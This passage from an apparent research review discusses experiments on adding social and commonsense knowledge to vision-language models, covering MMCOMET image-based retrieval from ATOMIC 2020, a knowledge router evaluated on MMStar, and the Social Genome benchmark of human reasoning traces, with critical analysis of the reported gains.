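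The emotion objective added 1.0 points, but the gain depended on the objective's weight in training. At a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, the model beat the 74.91% it reached without the objective. At 0.5, 0.7 and 1, it scored between 73.67% and 74.12%. Xie and Park chose the best weight using the same questions on which they report results, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller.

### Searching a knowledge graph with a picture

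ATOMIC 2020 contains many statements that could help explain a scene, but a question such as "What will she do next?" matches almost any event, so it is too vague to find the relevant ones. *MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) adds images to ATOMIC 2020 so that a program can search it with an image. It keeps 989,000 of the original triples and links their phrases to 3.9 million images.

Concrete phrases are easier to illustrate than feelings and motives, so the researchers sorted the phrases using published ratings of how concrete English words are. They matched the most concrete phrases to photographs in existing captioned collections and searched the web for the remaining 72% or so. Three raters then checked seven images for each of 1,140 phrases. At least five of the images fitted fully or partly for 87% of the phrases, and for 78% of those about how people react. For "PersonX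 loves PersonY's car", the search found pictures of love and pictures of cars, but none that showed the relationship between the two people and the car.

The search relies on CLIP, a model that gives an image and a text similar vectors when they belong together. For a new question about an image, the program works as follows:

1. It finds the 15 images in MMCOMET that look most like the new one.
2. It collects the phrases attached to them.
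3. It ranks the phrases by

s = ‖E_image − E_phrase‖ + ‖E_question − E_phrase‖,

where each E is a CLIP vector and the bars stand for the distance between two vectors. The phrases with the lowest s go into the model's prompt as text.

Suppose one phrase has a distance of 0.9 from the image and 1.2 from the question, and another has distances of 1.3 and 0.7. The second has the lower total, 2.0 against 2.1, so it ranks higher even though it fits the image less well. A phrase that resembles the question's wording can therefore displace one that describes the scene.

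Kim and colleagues tested this on VCR, a set of questions about images of people. VisualCOMET's images also come from VCR. They gave the model a question and had it choose the best rationale without first telling it the right answer. In the table, "text search" means the model received ATOMIC 2020 triples that a program had retrieved with a text query.

| Model | No knowledge | Text search | MMCOMET | Change with MMCOMET |
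|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.3% | 62.7% | 66.4% | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.1% | 71.1% | 72.4% | +0.3 |
| InternVL3 38B | 73.8% | 74.1% | 75.3% | +1.5 |

These gains are about as small as those on SocialIQA, but the part of VCR the researchers used has 26,534 questions, so a gain of 1.1 points is well beyond sampling error. The 0.3-point gain would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance only if there were fewer than about 6% of questions that exactly one of the two versions got right. The researchers also report the best setup for each model, which favours high scores.

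Text search lowered the accuracy of both Qwen models. The triples it retrieved were plausible statements about people and events, selected as related to the question, but they often did not fit the scene. Such statements can cause more errors than they correct.

The pictures attached to the graph may matter less than the use of the question's own image in the search. Kim and colleagues tried several search methods, including one that compares the new image and question directly with the phrases and doesn't use the attached pictures, and found negligible differences in performance. Another of their tests suggests that the pictures do help. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 66.4% with both sources of pictures, 64.4% with only the captioned collections and 63.1% with only web images. However, leaving out a source may also have left out phrases.

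Social knowledge seems to have contributed little. ATOMIC's social relations supplied 56% of the phrases retrieved for VCR, but excluding these relations lowered InternVL3's accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.9% and left Qwen3-VL 8B's at 66.4%. Other phrases probably compensated, since many describe events involving people. Still, accuracy should have fallen further if knowledge of motives and feelings were producing the gain.

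### When the right phrase leads to the wrong answer

In one VCR example, someone in the picture is surprised, and the search returned the phrase "widens eyes in alarm". The phrase fits the scene, but the model still chose a wrong rationale about the social situation. Kim and colleagues describe misusing a relevant phrase as one of two common kinds of failure. The other involves questions about small details of objects or actions, where the model could not connect a general phrase with anything in the picture.

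Their successes can also be hard to explain. On a question about what a person will do next, MMCOMET supplied "Person comes near Person" and "to notice that more is needed", and the model switched to the right rationale. Neither phrase states a norm or a usual motive that would settle the question. With over 26,000 questions, some answers will change from wrong to right whatever text the prompt contains, so a few corrected examples can't show that the supplied phrases caused the change.

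People rated retrieved phrases as helpful even in cases where MMCOMET had not improved on the model's unaided result. Eleven raters judged the knowledge retrieved for 20 examples in each of four tasks, giving it an average of 3.1 for relevance and 2.9 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

The researchers then trained a small program, a router, to decide when to add phrases and of what kind. From the question, the image, the phrases and the model's confidence, it predicts how much the phrases would raise the probability of the right answer relative to the strongest wrong one. If the predicted benefit is too small, the model answers without them. They evaluated it on 500 questions from MMStar, a general test of image understanding that includes mathematics and science:

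| Model | No knowledge | Phrases always added | Phrases added by the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 71.6% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.6% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| LLaVA 34B | 50.6% | 47.2% | 50.8% |

Adding phrases to every question made all four models worse. The router removed that loss, but its best gain over adding no knowledge was one point, equal to five questions. On VCR, the test that is mostly about people, it gained at most 0.1 points.

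### Explanations written by people

All these experiments score only the final answer, but Mathur and colleagues also examined the reasons models give. They took 272 one-minute videos and 1,486 questions from the part of Social-IQ 2.0 whose answers were not online, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. They dropped questions for which at least two people had found more than one plausible answer.

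Paid participants in the United States watched each video and wrote the steps that lead to the right answer, which the form highlighted. They tagged each step as visual, verbal (the words spoken), vocal (tone of voice) or none of these, and marked whether it drew on external knowledge, such as a norm or a cultural expectation. For example, "the woman takes a step back with her mouth wide open" is a visual step, while "the woman is surprised" draws on external knowledge of how people show surprise. The researchers call each list of steps a reasoning trace, and two of them checked every trace.

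The 1,486 traces contain 5,777 steps, about 3.9 per question. Of these steps, 44% cite something visible, 27% cite spoken words and 17% cite tone of voice. External knowledge appears in 51%, or about two steps per trace.

That 51% includes norms and motives, but also conclusions about particular people, such as "The woman is surprised," which rely on general knowledge that the steps don't state. A knowledge collection compiled from these steps would contain many interpretations of particular faces and gestures, and fewer general statements like those in ATOMIC.

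Knowing the right answer may also have shaped the traces, since justifying an answer is easier than finding one. In pilot studies, Mathur and colleagues collected traces with and without showing people the answer and found no difference in detail, structure or coherence. The knowledge people chose to mention could still have differed.

Other participants answered the questions without seeing the answers and got 85.3% right. The models scored lower:

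| Model | Accuracy without worked examples |
|---|---|
| People | 85.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% |
| LLaVA-Video (7 billion parameters) | 62.9% |
| LongVA (7 billion parameters) | 58.3% |

Of these models, only Gemini processed sound. GPT-4o reached 71.0% without audio, although people often relied on words and tone. It may have inferred much from faces and gestures, or the answer options may still contain clues like those in the first Social-IQ. A model's score without the video would help separate these explanations, but Mathur and colleagues don't report one.

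A model's explanation can also cite evidence the model never received. LongVA received no audio, yet it cited a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after describing her dissatisfied face. It had inferred the tone from the picture and presented it as a separate observation.

### Citing more knowledge without answering better

The benchmark includes a score for external knowledge. Let h be the number of steps marked as external knowledge in the human trace and m the number in the model's trace for the same question. The score counts the steps that the two have in common and cannot exceed h. The definition doesn't require the steps to express the same idea, so in effect it is

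matched external-knowledge steps = min(m, h).

If a person cites external knowledge twice, a model that cites it five times scores 2 and a model that cites it once scores 1. A perfect score would be about 2, averaged over all questions.

The researchers then placed up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. Each one had a question, its right answer and a human reasoning trace, all from other videos. The table shows how the score and the accuracy changed:

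| Worked examples | Gemini 1.5 Flash: matched steps | Gemini 1.5 Flash: accuracy | GPT-4o: matched steps | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 74.4% | 0.62 | 71.0% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 70.3% | 0.91 | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 70.7% | 0.76 | 46.2% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 70.5% | 1.04 | 63.3% |
| 8 | 1.69 | 63.9% | 1.16 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 1.68 | 65.3% | 1.24 | 71.3% |

With 16 examples, Gemini cited external knowledge almost as often as people did, and its accuracy was 9.1 points lower, which is about 135 more wrong answers. GPT-4o's matched steps doubled. Its accuracy fell to 46.2% with two examples, then recovered with 16 to almost the same level as with none.

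Mathur and colleagues conclude that human traces can condition models to ground their reasoning in external knowledge. The other scores suggest a weaker interpretation, that the examples may have taught the models to label more of their steps as external knowledge without changing much of what those steps contained. The prompt asked models to tag each step as visual, verbal, vocal or external knowledge, so a step with one tag couldn't count under another. As Gemini's matched external knowledge steps rose by 0.70 per trace, its matched visual, verbal and vocal steps together fell by 0.67. For GPT-4o, external knowledge steps rose by 0.62 and the others fell by 0.71.

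LLaVA-Video's score also suggests this. It rose from 0.08 to 1.47 after a single example, while accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. One example about a different video can show the model how to use the tag, but it can't have taught the model much about people.

The researchers also compared the content of the steps by turning each step into a vector and counting how many of a model's steps came close to any step in the human trace. Gemini's count fell from 1.04 per question without examples to 0.65 with 16, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.62 to 0.46. The traces gained tags like those people used, but fewer of their steps resembled what people wrote.

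This experiment changed the prompt and measured what the models wrote. It did not test whether knowledge helps, because it didn't give the models any fact they lacked for a particular question. The examples were also chosen at random, and in EgoNormia random examples helped GPT-4o much less than examples of similar situations did.

The researchers also ran each test with a prompt that asked for the answer alone, and Gemini's accuracy still fell, from 75.6% without examples to 63.5% with 16. The examples therefore lowered accuracy whether or not the model wrote out its reasons, so the table does not show that citing knowledge made Gemini worse.

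### Step-by-step answers

Comparing the two prompts also shows what writing a trace did for the answer:

| Model | No examples: answer only | No examples: with trace | 16 examples: answer only | 16 examples: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.6% | 74.4% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 71.0% | 65.2% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-Video | 61.4% | 62.9% | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| LongVA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 56.9% | 55.7% |

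Without examples, writing out the reasons changed accuracy by 1.5 points or less for all four models. The two stronger models lost slightly and the two weaker ones gained, as in the introspection paradox, but differences this small could be chance. Only GPT-4o clearly benefited, gaining four to six points when it was given four or more examples. Even that gain mostly made up for accuracy lost by adding the examples, since GPT-4o answered just as well with no examples and no trace.

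Mathur and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning suits social judgements less well than mathematics, because social judgements combine ambiguous cues from several people and moments. The human reasoning traces often branch. For example, a small lip movement may support an intermediate conclusion, which then combines with other evidence. Model traces tended to be flat lists, and in one case LLaVA-Video based its whole chain of reasoning on a false first premise.

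### Questions that people explain in one step

People can explain some judgements in few words, perhaps because they make them immediately. Mathur and colleagues expected models to do worst on questions that call for such judgements, where people seem to rely on implicit cues and context. They sorted the questions into five groups by the length of the human trace. Gemini scored 70% and LLaVA-Video 58% on the group with the shortest traces, and both scored 80% on the group with the longest. Each group had nearly 300 questions, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

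It is less certain that missing knowledge explains the gap. The researchers support their view with the first step of each trace, where external knowledge appears in 53% of one-step traces, 33% of five-step traces and 20% of ten-step traces. But participants had instructions to start with low-level observations and build up to higher-level ideas, so a long trace will tend to begin with something visible and bring in knowledge later. Across all steps of all traces, the share is 51%, almost the same as for one-step traces.

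A short trace can also mean that a participant was in a hurry. The instructions asked for five to ten steps where possible, but traces averaged fewer than four. Questions with long traces may have more visible evidence, which would make them easier for models regardless of what the models know about people.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024, and published Social Genome scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Related tests show that later models still had trouble judging people from video. On EgoNormia in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far below people. The Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 models in the MMCOMET study, also newer than GPT-4o, missed more than a quarter of the VCR questions without added knowledge. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026.

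The Social Genome traces would allow a more direct test than any of these. A researcher could take the external-knowledge steps from the human trace for a question, give them to a model along with the video, and compare the result with what the model produces when given steps from an unrelated video. The steps would first need rewriting as general statements so they don't give away the answer. For example, "the woman is surprised" would become "people often step back with their mouths open when something surprises them".
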